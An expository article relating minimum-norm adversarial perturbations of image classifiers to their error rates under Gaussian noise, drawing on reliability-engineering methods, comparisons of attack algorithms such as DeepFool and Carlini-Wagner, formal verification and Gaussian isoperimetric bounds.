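# Adversarial examples as most probable failure points, and the role of decision-boundary curvature

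## What does the nearest misclassified input have to do with the likeliest failure under noise?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) gives the example of a neural network that recognises a picture of a panda, but labels it a wombat after a change to the pixels that a human cannot see. Random noise, such as a camera sensor produces in poor light, also makes image classifiers mislabel some of the pictures they would otherwise get right. Researchers have mostly studied the two problems separately, but simple geometry connects them. Structural engineers have used the same geometry since the 1970s to estimate how often a beam or a bridge will fail under uncertain loads.

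A classifier takes an input with d numerical coordinates, computes a score for every class, and returns the class with the highest score as its label. A picture from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so its input dimension d is 3,072. Robustness concerns one unaltered input at a time, the clean input x0, which we assume the classifier labels correctly. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which two classes tie for the highest score. The error set lies beyond this boundary and contains all inputs near x0 that the classifier labels differently from x0's correct label. This definition assumes that a small disturbance does not change what the picture shows. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) make the same assumption explicitly in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in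 Noise* and describe it as common in work on random corruptions.

Many perturbations move x0 into the error set. The shortest, in Euclidean length, is the minimum-norm adversarial perturbation r*. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) defines it as the smallest vector r for which x0 + r receives a different label from x0, where an input exactly on the boundary counts as having a different label. The length ‖r*‖ is therefore the distance from the clean input x0 to the decision boundary.

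Gaussian noise of level σ adds to each coordinate an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The noise error rate p is the probability that x0 plus this noise lands in the error set. We want to know how much we can infer about p, which describes what happens on average, from r*, which describes the worst small change, and vice versa.

### Standard normal coordinates and the design point

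The connection is easiest to see after a change of units. Subtract x0 from every input and divide by σ:

u = (x − x0) / σ

The clean input moves to the origin, and the noise becomes a vector of d independent standard normal variables, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Its probability density at a point u is

(2π)^(−d/2) · exp(−‖u‖²/2)

This expression depends on u only through its distance from the origin, ‖u‖, and falls as that distance grows. The origin corresponds to the clean input x0, so the point of the error set with the highest density is the one nearest to x0. In the new coordinates that point is r*/σ.

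Engineers call it the design point, or the most probable failure point, and they call its distance from the origin the reliability index:

β = ‖r*‖ / σ

For any classifier, whatever the shape of its boundary, the densest point of the error set is the minimum-norm adversarial example. This holds at any noise level, since a larger σ shrinks β but does not change r*. The argument does require noise of equal strength in every coordinate. If some pixels were noisier than others, the densest point would be the nearest one in coordinates scaled by the noise level, which in general differs from the nearest one in the original image space.

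In *First Order and Second Reliability Methods*, a course chapter for engineers, Du (2005) describes the same steps for uncertain quantities of any kind. Loads and strengths are often not normally distributed, and converting them to standard normal variables can bend the failure boundary. With Gaussian pixel noise, the conversion only shifts and rescales the pixel values, so a flat boundary stays flat.

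The reliability index goes back to Hasofer and Lind's *Exact and Invariant Second-Moment Code Format* (1974). In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named adversarial examples and posed the search for them as a minimum-norm problem, looking for the smallest change that would produce a chosen wrong label while keeping every pixel within its legal range. They got an image-recognition network to label a series of unrelated pictures "ostrich". Gaussian noise can push pixels outside that range, so the problem matches the design point exactly only without that restriction.

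The word "invariant" in the 1974 title refers to a property that earlier indices lacked. Engineers describe failure by a function of the uncertain quantities that is negative when the structure fails, and an earlier index divided an estimate of that function's mean by an estimate of its standard deviation. Song's lecture notes, *Topics in Structural Reliability*, give two algebraically equivalent functions that describe exactly the same failures. The earlier index is 1.81 for one and 2.62 for the other, and the implied failure probabilities, 0.035 and 0.0044, differ by a factor of eight. The distance to the failure boundary does not depend on which equivalent function is used. For a classifier, any transformation of the scores that leaves all the labels unchanged therefore also leaves ‖r*‖ and β unchanged.

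Work on neural networks has since adopted the vocabulary of reliability engineering. *Fast Reliability Estimation for Neural Networks with Adversarial Attack-Driven Importance Sampling* (Tit and Furon, 2024) compares an estimator guided by adversarial attacks with the classical first- and second-order reliability methods. Thales Group's software package *Statistical Reliability ML* offers adversarial attacks as one way to find what its documentation calls the Most Probable Failure Point.

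### The error rate behind a flat boundary

To calculate the probability of an error, we need to know the shape of the error set as well as where the noise density peaks within it. The simplest assumption is that the boundary is a hyperplane, with the whole error set on its far side.

Let n be the unit vector pointing from the clean input straight at the boundary. The shortest route to a plane meets it at a right angle, so n has the same direction as r*, and in scaled coordinates the plane lies at distance β from the origin. A noise vector u crosses the plane exactly when its component along n, the inner product n·u, is at least β. That component is a weighted sum of independent standard normal variables whose squared weights add up to 1, which makes it a standard normal variable too. All the other directions drop out, because moving parallel to the plane never crosses it. A problem in thousands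 of dimensions has become a problem in one:

p = P(n·u ≥ β) = Φ(−β) = Φ(−‖r*‖/σ)

Here Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t. When the boundary is curved, engineers approximate it by its tangent plane at the design point and use the same formula. This gives the first-order estimate. A second-order estimate also corrects for the boundary's curvature at that point.

Du gives a small example. A mechanical component has a mean strength of 200 megapascals with a standard deviation of 20, and the stress on it has a mean of 150 with a standard deviation of 10. It fails when the stress exceeds the strength. At the design point, the strength is two standard deviations below its mean and the stress is one standard deviation above its mean, so both equal 160. The design point's distance from the origin is the square root of 2² + 1², or about 2.24, and the failure probability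 is Φ(−2.24), about 0.013. This answer is exact because the boundary between safety and failure is a straight line.

Under this formula, the error rate falls steeply as the index rises, from about 2.3% at an index of 2 to about 0.13% at 3 and about 3 in 10 million at 5. At an index of 5, an analyst sampling noisy copies of the input would need about 3.5 million copies, on average, to see one failure. *Gradient-Informed Neural Network Statistical Robustness Estimation* seeks an alternative to plain sampling for this reason: the failure probability around a single input can be too low for sampling to measure. The steepness also magnifies errors in ‖r*‖. If an attack overestimates ‖r*‖ by a tenth, an index of 5 becomes 5.5 and the estimated error rate drops by a factor of about 15.

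### A worked case in 3,072 dimensions

Ford and colleagues run the formula backwards, from an observed error rate to the distance at which a flat boundary would have to lie:

‖r*‖ = −σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Suppose a classifier with a flat boundary mislabels 1% of the noisy copies of a CIFAR-10 image at σ = 0.1, with pixel values from 0 to 1. Since Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33, the nearest error lies at distance 2.33σ, or about 0.23. A change of that length, spread evenly over the 3,072 coordinates, alters each by about 0.004. That is roughly one step on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels, which is too small for anyone to see.

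The length of a Gaussian noise vector is close to σ√d, which here is about 5.54. A 1% error rate under noise of this length therefore goes together with an error at distance 0.23, about 24 times closer. Ford and colleagues point out that this contrast comes entirely from the dimension. In three dimensions, with σ, p and ‖r*‖ unchanged, the noise has a typical length of only 0.17, so the nearest error, at 0.23, would lie farther away than most of the noise.

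The reason is that a long random vector spreads its length over all directions. The part of this 5.54-long vector that points along r* has a standard deviation of 0.1, the same as the noise in a single coordinate. It must reach 0.23 to cause an error, which happens once in a hundred draws. An attacker puts the whole change into that one direction, so a change of length 0.23 is enough.

Szegedy and colleagues had already measured a contrast of this kind on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each. For a network with two hidden layers of 200 units, adversarial changes with a root-mean-square size of 0.065 per pixel were enough to make it misclassify every training image. Larger Gaussian noise, with σ = 0.1, caused no errors recorded in their table, and noise with σ = 0.3 caused errors on 4.3% of the images. On the flat-boundary account, high dimension should produce a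 large gap between the adversarial change and the noise needed to cause errors, even for the simplest classifier. Ford and colleagues use this account to argue that adversarial examples are no closer than one should expect, although the finding had looked like evidence of strange blind spots.

### Highest density does not mean typical

In high dimension, errors under noise do not tend to resemble the design point, so the phrase "most probable failure point" is easy to misread.

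Density measures probability per unit of volume, and the volume available at a given distance grows rapidly with that distance. In scaled coordinates, the probability of finding a random point at distance ρ from the origin is proportional to ρ^(d−1) · exp(−ρ²/2), the standard distance distribution that *Failure Probability Estimation and Detection of Failure Surfaces via Adaptive Sequential Decomposition* (2023) also uses. The first factor reflects the surface area of a sphere of radius ρ, and the second is the falling density. Their product peaks near √d. For the CIFAR-10 case, almost all noise vectors have lengths between 5.3 and 5.8 in the original units, even though the density at the design point is more than 10^600 times the density at those lengths. The clean input has the highest density of all, yet a noisy copy almost never lands close to it.

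When the boundary is flat, an error depends only on the noise component along r*, so conditioning on an error changes that component and leaves the rest of the noise as it was. Broccardo and Royset (2026), in *Beyond the Design Point*, give the mean of that component as φ(β)/Φ(−β), where φ is the standard normal density. With β = 2.33 this is about 2.67, or 0.27 in pixel units, so the average failure lies only about 0.03 past the boundary in the direction of r*. Its distance from the clean input in all other directions combined is about 5.54, the same as for a correctly classified noisy copy. The line from x0 to such a failure is nearly perpendicular to r*, at about 87 degrees, and the failure is as far from the design point as it is from the clean image.

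Broccardo and Royset therefore use the design point to describe the boundary, as the most likely place to cross it, and propose a separate "mean failure point" to represent the state of a system that has failed. With a flat boundary, the two lie on the same ray from the origin, with the mean failure point slightly farther out. Individual failures therefore tend, modestly, in the direction of the design point. Averaging 10,000 noise vectors that cause errors would shrink the part perpendicular to r* to a length of about 0.06, while the part along r* would stay at 0.27.

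The distinction also helps explain a remark by Szegedy and colleagues, who described adversarial examples as low-probability "pockets" that are hard to find by randomly sampling around an input. Random samples almost never fall close to the design point, but the region behind the boundary can be large. In the worked case, it is half of the input space, and noise lands in it 1% of the time.

### What the estimate assumes

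The distance ‖r*‖ puts almost no limit on the noise error rate unless we know something about the error set's shape. In the CIFAR-10 example, the nearest error is at distance 0.23 and σ = 0.1. If the error set were a tiny speck at that distance, noise would practically never hit it and p would be close to 0. If it were everything at least 0.23 from the input, practically every noisy copy would fall in it and p would be close to 1. The first-order estimate of 1% depends on two assumptions that exclude such cases.

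The boundary around the design point must be nearly flat. This condition is easy to meet in a problem with two or three variables, because most failures occur close to the design point, where any smooth surface is nearly flat. In high dimension, the noisy copies reach the boundary far to the side of the design point. A plane that touches the boundary at the design point must still approximate it well at sideways distances of about 5.54, which is 24 times the distance from the original input to the boundary, and curvature too slight to notice in any one direction can add up across three thousand directions. Reliability engineers have met the same difficulty. Zhang, Xu and Zio write that the design point and its surroundings become less relevant to failure probabilities as the number of variables grows, and Breitung, in *Is it time to adjust the sails?*, holds that finding design points is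 not enough in high-dimensional spaces.

A single nearest point must also account for most of the error rate. *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples* (2015), an early attempt to predict a classifier's errors under Gaussian noise, explicitly made this assumption and used only the most dominant direction. The assumption is often reasonable. If a second stretch of flat boundary lay at distance 0.33 in the CIFAR-10 case, it would contribute about one twentieth as many errors as the stretch at 0.23. At half the noise level, it would contribute about one eighty-thousandth as many, so the nearest point's share of the errors grows as the noise shrinks.

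Several misclassified points can tie for nearest. A ten-class classifier has up to nine boundaries around a clean input, one for each wrong label. Even if all nine are flat and lie at distance 0.23, the error rate can be anywhere from 1% to 9%, because the error set is a union of nine half-spaces. Breitung therefore requires a sound method to find every point at the minimum distance. He warns that this is a hard global optimisation problem, in which a search can easily settle on a point that is nearest only within its own neighbourhood.

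## How is the nearest misclassified input found?

The minimum-norm adversarial perturbation r* solves a constrained minimisation problem:

minimise ‖r‖ subject to label(x0 + r) ≠ label(x0)

Reliability engineers solve the same problem in scaled coordinates. *Programming Geotechnical Reliability Algorithms using Generative AI* (2025) states it as minimising ‖u‖ subject to g(u) = 0, where g is zero on the boundary between safety and failure. For a classifier, the matching function f(x) is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. It is positive where the classifier is correct, zero on the decision boundary and negative in the error set.

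If f is linear, with f(x) = w·x + b, the smallest change to x0 that reaches the decision boundary is r* = −f(x0)·w/‖w‖². A neural network has no such formula, but we can quickly compute the value of f at any input and its gradient ∇f, which gives the direction in which f rises fastest. The simplest searches use these to approximate f with a linear function, solve the linear problem, move to the solution and repeat.

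### Projecting x0 or projecting the current point

Suppose the search has reached the input x_i, and let r_i = x_i − x0 be the perturbation so far. The linear approximation of f at x_i places the boundary on the hyperplane f(x_i) + ∇f(x_i)·(x − x_i) = 0.

The Hasofer-Lind-Rackwitz-Fiessler (HLRF) iteration has been in use in reliability engineering since 1978. It moves to the point on this hyperplane nearest to the clean input x0:

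r_(i+1) = [(∇f·r_i − f(x_i)) / ‖∇f‖²] · ∇f

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, introduced an attack that moves to the point on the hyperplane nearest to the current input x_i:

r_(i+1) = r_i − [f(x_i) / ‖∇f‖²] · ∇f

Subtracting the HLRF result from the DeepFool result leaves

r_i − [(∇f·r_i) / ‖∇f‖²] · ∇f

This is the tangential part of r_i, which runs parallel to the linearised boundary. DeepFool keeps it and HLRF discards it. Both methods take the same first step because r_0 is zero and has no tangential part.

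At the nearest point of a smooth boundary, f is zero and r* is perpendicular to the boundary. HLRF can stop only where both conditions hold, though such a point may be only locally nearest. DeepFool can stop anywhere on the boundary. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues point out that, for two classes, their algorithm is Newton's method for solving f(x) = 0. This single equation in thousands of unknowns has a surface of solutions, and nothing in the update directs it towards the closest one. They call the algorithm greedy and say it is not guaranteed to find the optimal perturbation.

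With more than two classes, DeepFool approximates the boundary between the original class and each other class as a hyperplane, then steps to the closest one. It repeats this until the label changes. The steps often converge to a point exactly on the boundary, so the method lengthens the final perturbation by 2% to cross it.

### A curved boundary in two dimensions

Put x0 at the origin of a plane with coordinates a and b, and let

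f(a, b) = 2 − a − b + a²/2

The boundary is the parabola b = 2 − a + a²/2. Its nearest point to the origin is about (0.61, 1.58), at distance 1.69.

At the origin f = 2 and the gradient is (−1, −1), so both methods step to (1, 1). There f = 0.5 and the gradient is (0, −1), which makes the linearised boundary the horizontal line b = 1.5. DeepFool goes to the point on this line nearest to (1, 1), which is (1, 1.5). Since f is exactly zero there, the search ends. The resulting perturbation has length 1.80, about 7% longer than the shortest one, and is 34 degrees away from the perpendicular to the boundary.

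HLRF goes to the point on the same line nearest to the origin, (0, 1.5), and so drops the tangential part (1, 0). Its next step returns to (1, 1), so it alternates between these two points forever. Near the design point, a full HLRF step multiplies a small sideways error by the product of the distance and the boundary's curvature. That product is about 1.4 here, so the error grows.

If every step after the first covers only half the distance, the search visits (0.5, 1.25) and (0.63, 1.38) and converges to the true nearest point. Song presents this kind of step-size control as the standard remedy. The method uses a merit function, the sum of half the squared distance from the origin and a multiple of |g|, and shortens any step that does not lower it. In his worked example, the merit function starts at 78.7. A full step would raise it to 126.8, so the method takes a half step instead, which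 lowers it to 74.6.

### How far DeepFool misses on trained networks

Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2023), in *SuperDeepFool*, measured the cosine of the angle between DeepFool's perturbation and the gradient at the input where DeepFool stopped. A cosine of 1 would mean that the perturbation was perpendicular to the boundary. On CIFAR-10 it was 0.89 for LeNet, a small network, but 0.14 (an angle of 82 degrees) for a ResNet-18 and 0.21 for a WideResNet-28-10, which are much deeper. The perturbations also tended to overshoot the boundary, and on the ResNet-18 many still changed the label after being shortened by almost a tenth.

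Their remedy, SuperDeepFool, runs DeepFool until the label changes, projects x0 onto the boundary linearised at that point, and repeats. When f is zero, this projection is the HLRF step. The cosines rose to 0.72 and 0.80. On a conventionally trained WideResNet-28-10, the median perturbation fell from 0.26 to 0.09, while the number of gradient computations per image rose from 14 to 25. DeepFool therefore overestimated the typical distance by a factor of almost three.

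### Penalties and search radii

Carlini and Wagner's attack, from 2017, replaces the constraint with a penalty. In its basic form, it minimises

‖r‖² + c · max(f(x0 + r), 0)

The second term is positive as long as the label is correct and vanishes once it changes. If the weight c is too small, the minimum leaves the label unchanged. If c is very large, the penalty far outweighs the length term, and the optimiser does little to keep r short. The attack therefore repeats the minimisation for a series of weights and keeps the shortest perturbation that worked. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues counted 90,000 gradient computations per image on CIFAR-10, for a median distance of 0.12. On an MNIST network trained to resist attacks, the attack succeeded on fewer than 5% of the images. ALMA, a later method that replaces the fixed penalty with an augmented Lagrangian, succeeded on all of them with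 1,000 gradient computations each.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) works with a fixed radius ε. *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026) describes PGD as taking repeated small steps and projecting the input back into the permitted region, here the ball of radius ε around x0. The steps follow the gradient of the classifier's loss, which measures how badly it does on the correct label. To search for the smallest distance, an analyst runs PGD at increasing radii and records the smallest one at which it succeeds. Some comparisons of distance with noise error rates use this procedure. A success at radius ε proves that ‖r*‖ is at most ε, but a failure doesn't prove that ‖r*‖ is larger, because PGD may miss a misclassified input inside the ball. The spacing of the radii also limits the precision of the result, and each additional radius requires another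 run.

The Fast Minimum-Norm attack (FMN) changes the radius during a single run by alternating two updates, which Floris, Mura and colleagues describe in *Improving Fast Minimum-Norm Attacks with Hyperparameter Optimization*. One takes a PGD step within the current radius. The other shrinks the radius if the attack has found a misclassified input and enlarges it if not, by amounts that decrease over the run.

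The choice of loss can matter more than the search method. Floris and colleagues attacked nine networks, all trained for robustness, on 100 CIFAR-10 images, allowing each pixel value to change by up to 8/255. With a loss based on the difference between class scores, the FMN attack left between 64% and 68% of the images correctly classified, averaged over the networks. With cross-entropy, the usual training loss, it left between 83% and 96%. The networks were the same, so they appeared more robust with cross-entropy only because the attack was weaker.

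### Recent comparisons of attacks

*Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) reports tests of 102 attack implementations on nine networks for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The benchmark scores each attack by how closely it approaches a reference built from the shortest perturbation that any attack found for each image. The software library made a large difference. On CIFAR-10, the same attack scored 90.9% with AdvLib's implementation and 26% with ART's.

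Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, combined several minimum-norm attacks and kept the shortest result for each image. They chose the combination on 17 networks and tested it on 13 others. For Euclidean distance, it consists of a primal-dual gradient method, a version of PGD that adapts its radius, and ALMA. Some runs start from random points, and others target each of the nine most likely wrong classes in turn. With 12,000 passes through the network per image, the combination scored between 98.4% and 99.95% on the 13 test networks. AutoAttack, a widely used set of four attacks that measures robustness at one chosen radius at a time, scored between 93.7% and 99.99%. The combination matched or beat AutoAttack on 12 of the 13 networks.

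These scores measure agreement among attacks. Scionis and colleagues state that every attack returns an upper bound on the true minimum distance, and that their reference is only the best result from a particular pool of attacks. If every attack in the pool misses the same nearby error, the score can still be 100%. The attacks also keep pixel values between 0 and 1, which can lengthen the shortest perturbation but never shorten it.

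### Proving a distance

A complete verifier can rule out errors that attacks might have missed. It represents the network as exact mathematical constraints and searches for a misclassified input within a given radius of the original input. If it runs to completion, it returns either such an input or a proof that none exists. Repeating the search at different radii narrows the range for the distance to the nearest misclassified input, which lies between the largest radius proved safe and the smallest radius at which an error is known. For networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged, verification is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in all cases.

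In *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, Bosman, Berger and colleagues (2025) applied this procedure to 12 fully connected MNIST networks. For each network, they used the first 100 training images and the first 100 test images, leaving out any that the network misclassified. They tested radii 0.002 apart and limited each query to one hour of processor time. Only 61 of the 2,301 image-network pairs ended with a wider bracket because queries ran out of time or memory. Finding a bracket for a training image took 3.5 hours of processor time on average.

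The method required too much computation on harder problems. On a fully connected CIFAR-10 network, no query succeeded for 30% of the test images, and for versions trained on adversarial examples the share was 51% or 62%. For convolutional networks, the usual design for images, it was between 19% and 22% after ordinary training and between 47% and 60% after adversarial training. For convolutional networks that classify German traffic signs, the verifier usually returned some answer, but failed queries widened the bracket for 85% to 100% of the images, and the proven safe radius was often zero. Bosman and colleagues excluded the CIFAR-10 networks and these traffic-sign networks from further analysis, and they note that current verifiers do not scale to state-of-the-art networks.

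Their distances also differ from the one that determines β, because they measured the largest change to any single pixel (the ℓ∞ norm) and β depends on the Euclidean distance ‖r*‖. Kielhöfer, Bosman and colleagues say in *Robustness Margin* that most verifiers support the ℓ∞ norm. If the nearest error in that norm is at distance ε, ‖r*‖ lies between ε and ε√d. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so √d is 28. An exact ℓ∞ distance of 0.05 would place ‖r*‖ between 0.05 and 1.4, and at σ = 0.1 it would place β between 0.5 and 14. Even a perfectly verified ℓ∞ distance therefore constrains the noise error rate very little.

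### What an overestimated distance does to the error estimate

An attack can only overestimate ‖r*‖, and therefore β, which makes the first-order estimate Φ(−β) too small. Suppose the true β is 3 and the attack's perturbation gives 3.5. The estimate should be 0.00135, or about 1 error in 740 noisy copies. The attack gives 0.00023, or about 1 in 4,300, which is too low by a factor of almost six.

The median distances that Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues measured on the conventionally trained WideResNet-28-10 show how much the choice of attack matters. The table converts each median into a first-order estimate at σ = 0.03, as though all the medians belonged to one image. DDN is the Euclidean attack from which FMN was developed. FMN failed on 2.7% of the images in the test that produced its figures.

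| Attack | Median distance | Gradient computations per image | β at σ = 0.03 | Φ(−β) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 0.26 | 14 | 8.7 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁸ |
| DDN | 0.13 | 100 | 4.3 | 7 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Carlini and Wagner | 0.12 | 90,000 | 4.0 | 3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| FMN | 0.11 | 100 | 3.7 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| ALMA | 0.10 | 100 | 3.3 | 4 × 10⁻⁴ |
| SuperDeepFool | 0.09 | 25 | 3.0 | 1.3 × 10⁻³ |

Based on DeepFool's distance, the estimated error rate under noise would be practically zero, while SuperDeepFool's distance would give more than one error per thousand noisy copies. Even the estimates from ALMA and SuperDeepFool differ by a factor of three, although their median distances differ by only 0.01. An analyst should therefore run several attacks and use the shortest perturbation found.

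A proven lower bound on the Euclidean distance limits how much an attack can overestimate it. If a verifier showed that β was at least 2.5 and the best attack gave 3.5, the first-order estimate would lie between 0.00023 and 0.0062. That range covers only the uncertainty about the distance, and the actual noise error rate could still fall outside it if the boundary is curved.

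## How well does the distance to the nearest error predict the error rate under noise?

The first-order formula, p = Φ(−‖r*‖/σ), relates the error rate under noise, p, to the distance to the nearest error, ‖r*‖. Researchers can measure the two separately. An attack gives an estimate of ‖r*‖, and running the classifier on many noisy copies of an image gives an estimate of p. If the boundary around the image is flat, the two estimates should satisfy the formula, apart from errors in the attack and sampling.

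### Distance against noise level

Ford and colleagues made this comparison for five image classifiers. Three were versions of a CIFAR-10 network: one with ordinary training, one trained on images with added Gaussian noise, and one trained on adversarial examples. The other two were ImageNet networks, one trained with noise and one without. For the noisy training images, they drew the noise's standard deviation σ at random between 0 and 0.4.

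For each test image, they found the σ at which the classifier mislabelled 1% of the noisy copies. If the boundary were flat, the nearest error would be 2.33σ away. They then used PGD to search for the nearest error, up to a distance of 1, and plotted its distance against σ.

Most points lay close to the straight line that a flat boundary predicts. Training on noise and training on adversarial examples both increased σ and the distance on average, but noise training had more effect on σ and adversarial training had more effect on the distance. The adversarially trained network was therefore furthest from the line, and its nearest errors were farther from the clean image than a flat boundary would predict from its error rate under noise.

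The plot may make the agreement look better than it is for a single image, because each point shows the medians of a group of 50 images, which hides much of the variation between them. The search was also limited to distance 1, so any image whose nearest error lay farther away still appears at 1. For a flat boundary, the distance reaches 1 at σ = 0.43.

Ford and colleagues used the error rate under noise to predict the distance to the nearest error. The reverse prediction is much harder, because small errors in the distance become large errors in the rate. For example, if the true error rate is 1%, a point 20% above the line still looks close to it on the plot, but the first-order estimate from its distance would be 0.26%, about a quarter of the true rate. The plot is good evidence that adversarial examples are about as close as errors under noise would suggest, but much weaker evidence that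 the distance can predict a small error rate.

### Three images in detail

Ford and colleagues also drew two-dimensional slices of the input space, each passing through a clean image, an error caused by noise and an error found by PGD. The boundary looks nearly straight in the two slices they chose for the main text. They give enough numbers to check the formula in three cases. The last column of the table is the first-order estimate, calculated from the distance that PGD found.

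| Image and errors counted | σ | Observed error rate | Distance for a flat boundary | Distance found by PGD | Φ(−β) from that distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, labelled "frog" | 0.04 | 0.21% | 0.115 | 0.159 | 0.0035% |
| CIFAR-10, any wrong label | 0.05 | 1.7% | 0.106 | 0.12 | 0.8% |
| ImageNet, labelled "miniature poodle" | 0.08 | 0.1% | 0.247 | 0.189 | 0.9% |

The distances agree to within 40%, but the error rates differ by factors of about 60, 2 and 9. In the frog case, the first-order estimate of the error rate is too low, which could mean that PGD missed a closer error. In the poodle case, the estimate is too high, and a better attack could only raise it further.

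For the frog case, Ford and colleagues report a predicted distance of 0.081, but the formula gives 0.115. A prediction of 0.081 would require an error rate of about 2.1%, ten times the rate they report, so one of the two numbers may have a misplaced decimal point. If the true rate was 2.1%, the error that PGD found was twice as far away as predicted.

The ImageNet picture shows a panda. When Ford and colleagues let the attack target any wrong label, it found an image at distance 0.024 that the network labelled "indri", a kind of lemur. This error is about eight times closer than the poodle error. If the boundary there were flat, 38% of the noisy copies would cross it at σ = 0.08. The reported rate of 0.1% includes only copies labelled as poodles, so it can't be used to test this prediction. The example shows that a slice can have a nearly straight boundary and still miss a much closer error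 in another direction.

Averaging errors provides another check on the shape of the error set. If the set is a half-space, the average of any points in it must also lie in it. Ford and colleagues averaged a large number of noise-induced errors around a CIFAR-10 image. The network still misclassified the average, even though it lay only 0.33 from the clean image, compared with about 2.8 for a typical noisy copy at that noise level.

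### Does increasing the distance reduce errors under noise?

If the formula holds, a defence that moves the boundary away from the clean image should also lower the noise error rate. Ford and colleagues tested several published ImageNet defences, including JPEG compression, reduced colour depth and random resizing, and none improved accuracy under Gaussian noise. Other researchers had already shown that these defences hide useful gradients from the attacker but leave the nearby errors in place. Measuring accuracy under noise requires no gradients, so a defence can't pass this test by hiding them. In the abstract of the conference version, Ford and colleagues recommend error rates on noisy images as a computationally practical way to evaluate defences.

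The test can also reject a defence that works, as it does for an MNIST network trained on adversarial examples. The network resisted small changes to every pixel, but it classified only 78.2% of images correctly under noise of σ = 0.3, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network. Ford and colleagues attribute this to thresholding. MNIST pixels are mostly black or white, so a network can remove small changes by treating each pixel as one or the other. If the threshold is halfway between black and white, noise of σ = 0.3 pushes about 37 of the 784 pixels (5%) across it. The network's output changes abruptly at the threshold, so a linear approximation fails.

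The link between distance and the error rate under Gaussian noise also doesn't extend to every kind of image corruption. Ford and colleagues tested the CIFAR-10 networks on a standard set of corrupted images. Accuracy under shot noise, the random variation of a sensor in poor light, was 59.3% after ordinary training, 82.8% after adversarial training and 91.8% after training on Gaussian noise with σ up to 0.1. Under a severe change in contrast, the order reversed, and the accuracies were 85.7%, 55.3% and 19.4%. A change in contrast moves all the pixels in a coordinated way, so its component along r* doesn't follow the normal distribution that holds for Gaussian noise.

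### What holds for every classifier

The measurements so far describe particular networks. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a theorem from the 1970s, holds for any classifier and any shape of error set. It concerns the distance from a noisy copy of the image to its own nearest error. If noise of level σ causes errors at rate p, then

P(a noisy copy lies within distance t of an error) ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + t/σ)

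The right-hand side reaches one half when t = −σΦ⁻¹(p). For any p below one half, the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error is therefore at most

−σΦ⁻¹(p)

This expression also gives the distance from the clean image to a flat boundary. With p = 1% and σ = 0.1, at least half of the noisy copies lie within 0.23 of an error, and at least 99% lie within 0.47. Even with an error rate of one in a million, half of them would lie within 0.48 of an error, although on CIFAR-10 they lie about 5.54 from the clean image.

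Among all error sets with the same probability, half-spaces keep the noisy copies farthest from an error, and the inequality becomes an equality for them.

The clean image has no comparable guarantee. Suppose that a CIFAR-10 classifier is correct everywhere within distance 5.71 of the clean image and wrong beyond it. At σ = 0.1, about 1% of the noisy copies land outside that ball, so the error rate p is about 1%. The median noisy copy is only about 0.17 from an error, as the theorem requires, but the clean image is 5.71 from one. An error rate of 1% therefore guarantees only that some error lies within 5.71 of the clean image, which is about 25 times the distance to a flat boundary with the same error rate. The much shorter distances in Ford and colleagues' plots are an empirical observation about trained networks.

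They also measured the quantity that the theorem bounds, the median distance from noisy copies of an image to the nearest error. They drew 1,000 noisy copies of each test image, ran PGD from each copy and took the median distance. For all five networks, the medians were close to the theoretical maximum. PGD can only overestimate a distance, so the true medians may be somewhat lower. But no method could have increased them much without also reducing the error rate under noise. Ford and colleagues conclude that adversarial training increases the distance from noisy CIFAR-10 images to the nearest error mainly by reducing the error rate under noise.

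Those errors are difficult to eliminate. Ford and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network with noise of σ = 0.15. Under that noise, it correctly classified 99.9% of its training images but only 77.5% of the test images. Another network, trained and tested at σ = 0.1, misclassified at least one in 1,000 noisy copies for about 40% of the test images. By the theorem, half of the noisy copies of each of those images lie within 0.31 of an error.

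### Why random noise can miss a nearby error

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*, found that random changes rarely cause errors even when they are several times longer than a successful adversarial change. They call this the paradox of apparent stability.

Their simplest mathematical model has two classes of data, each spread over a ball of radius 1 in d dimensions. The centres are 2h apart, and the classifier separates the classes with a flat boundary halfway between them. When h is small, the balls overlap almost completely. In high dimension, however, nearly all the points in each ball lie close to the plane through its centre parallel to the boundary. This plane is on the correct side of the boundary, at distance h from it.

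When the data are uniform within each ball, Sutton and colleagues prove three bounds:

- The probability that the classifier mislabels a clean point is at most ½(1 − h²)^(d/2).
- The probability that no change of length s can make it mislabel the point is at most ½(1 − (s − h)²)^(d/2), for s between h and 1 + h.
- The probability that a random change, drawn from a ball of radius s, leads to a wrong label is at most (1 − (h/(1 + s))²)^(d/2), for s above h.

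When d = 10,000 and h = 0.05, the classifier is wrong on at most about 2 clean points in a million, and an adversarial change of length 0.1 succeeds on all but about 2 points in a million. A random change of length up to 0.5 causes an error at most 0.4% of the time.

The theorems also cover non-uniform data whose density is at most A^d times the uniform density, but each bound is then multiplied by A^d. With h = 0.05, the first bound shrinks with dimension only if A is below about 1.00125. For data even slightly more concentrated, this bound becomes useless in high dimension.

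This model has a flat boundary, so the first-order formula applies. In d dimensions, a point at the typical distance h from the boundary has a reliability index of about h√d/s under random changes of length s. If s is 2.5, which is 50 times h, the error rate is about Φ(−2), or 2.3%, in 10,000 dimensions and about 1 in 8 billion in 100,000 dimensions.

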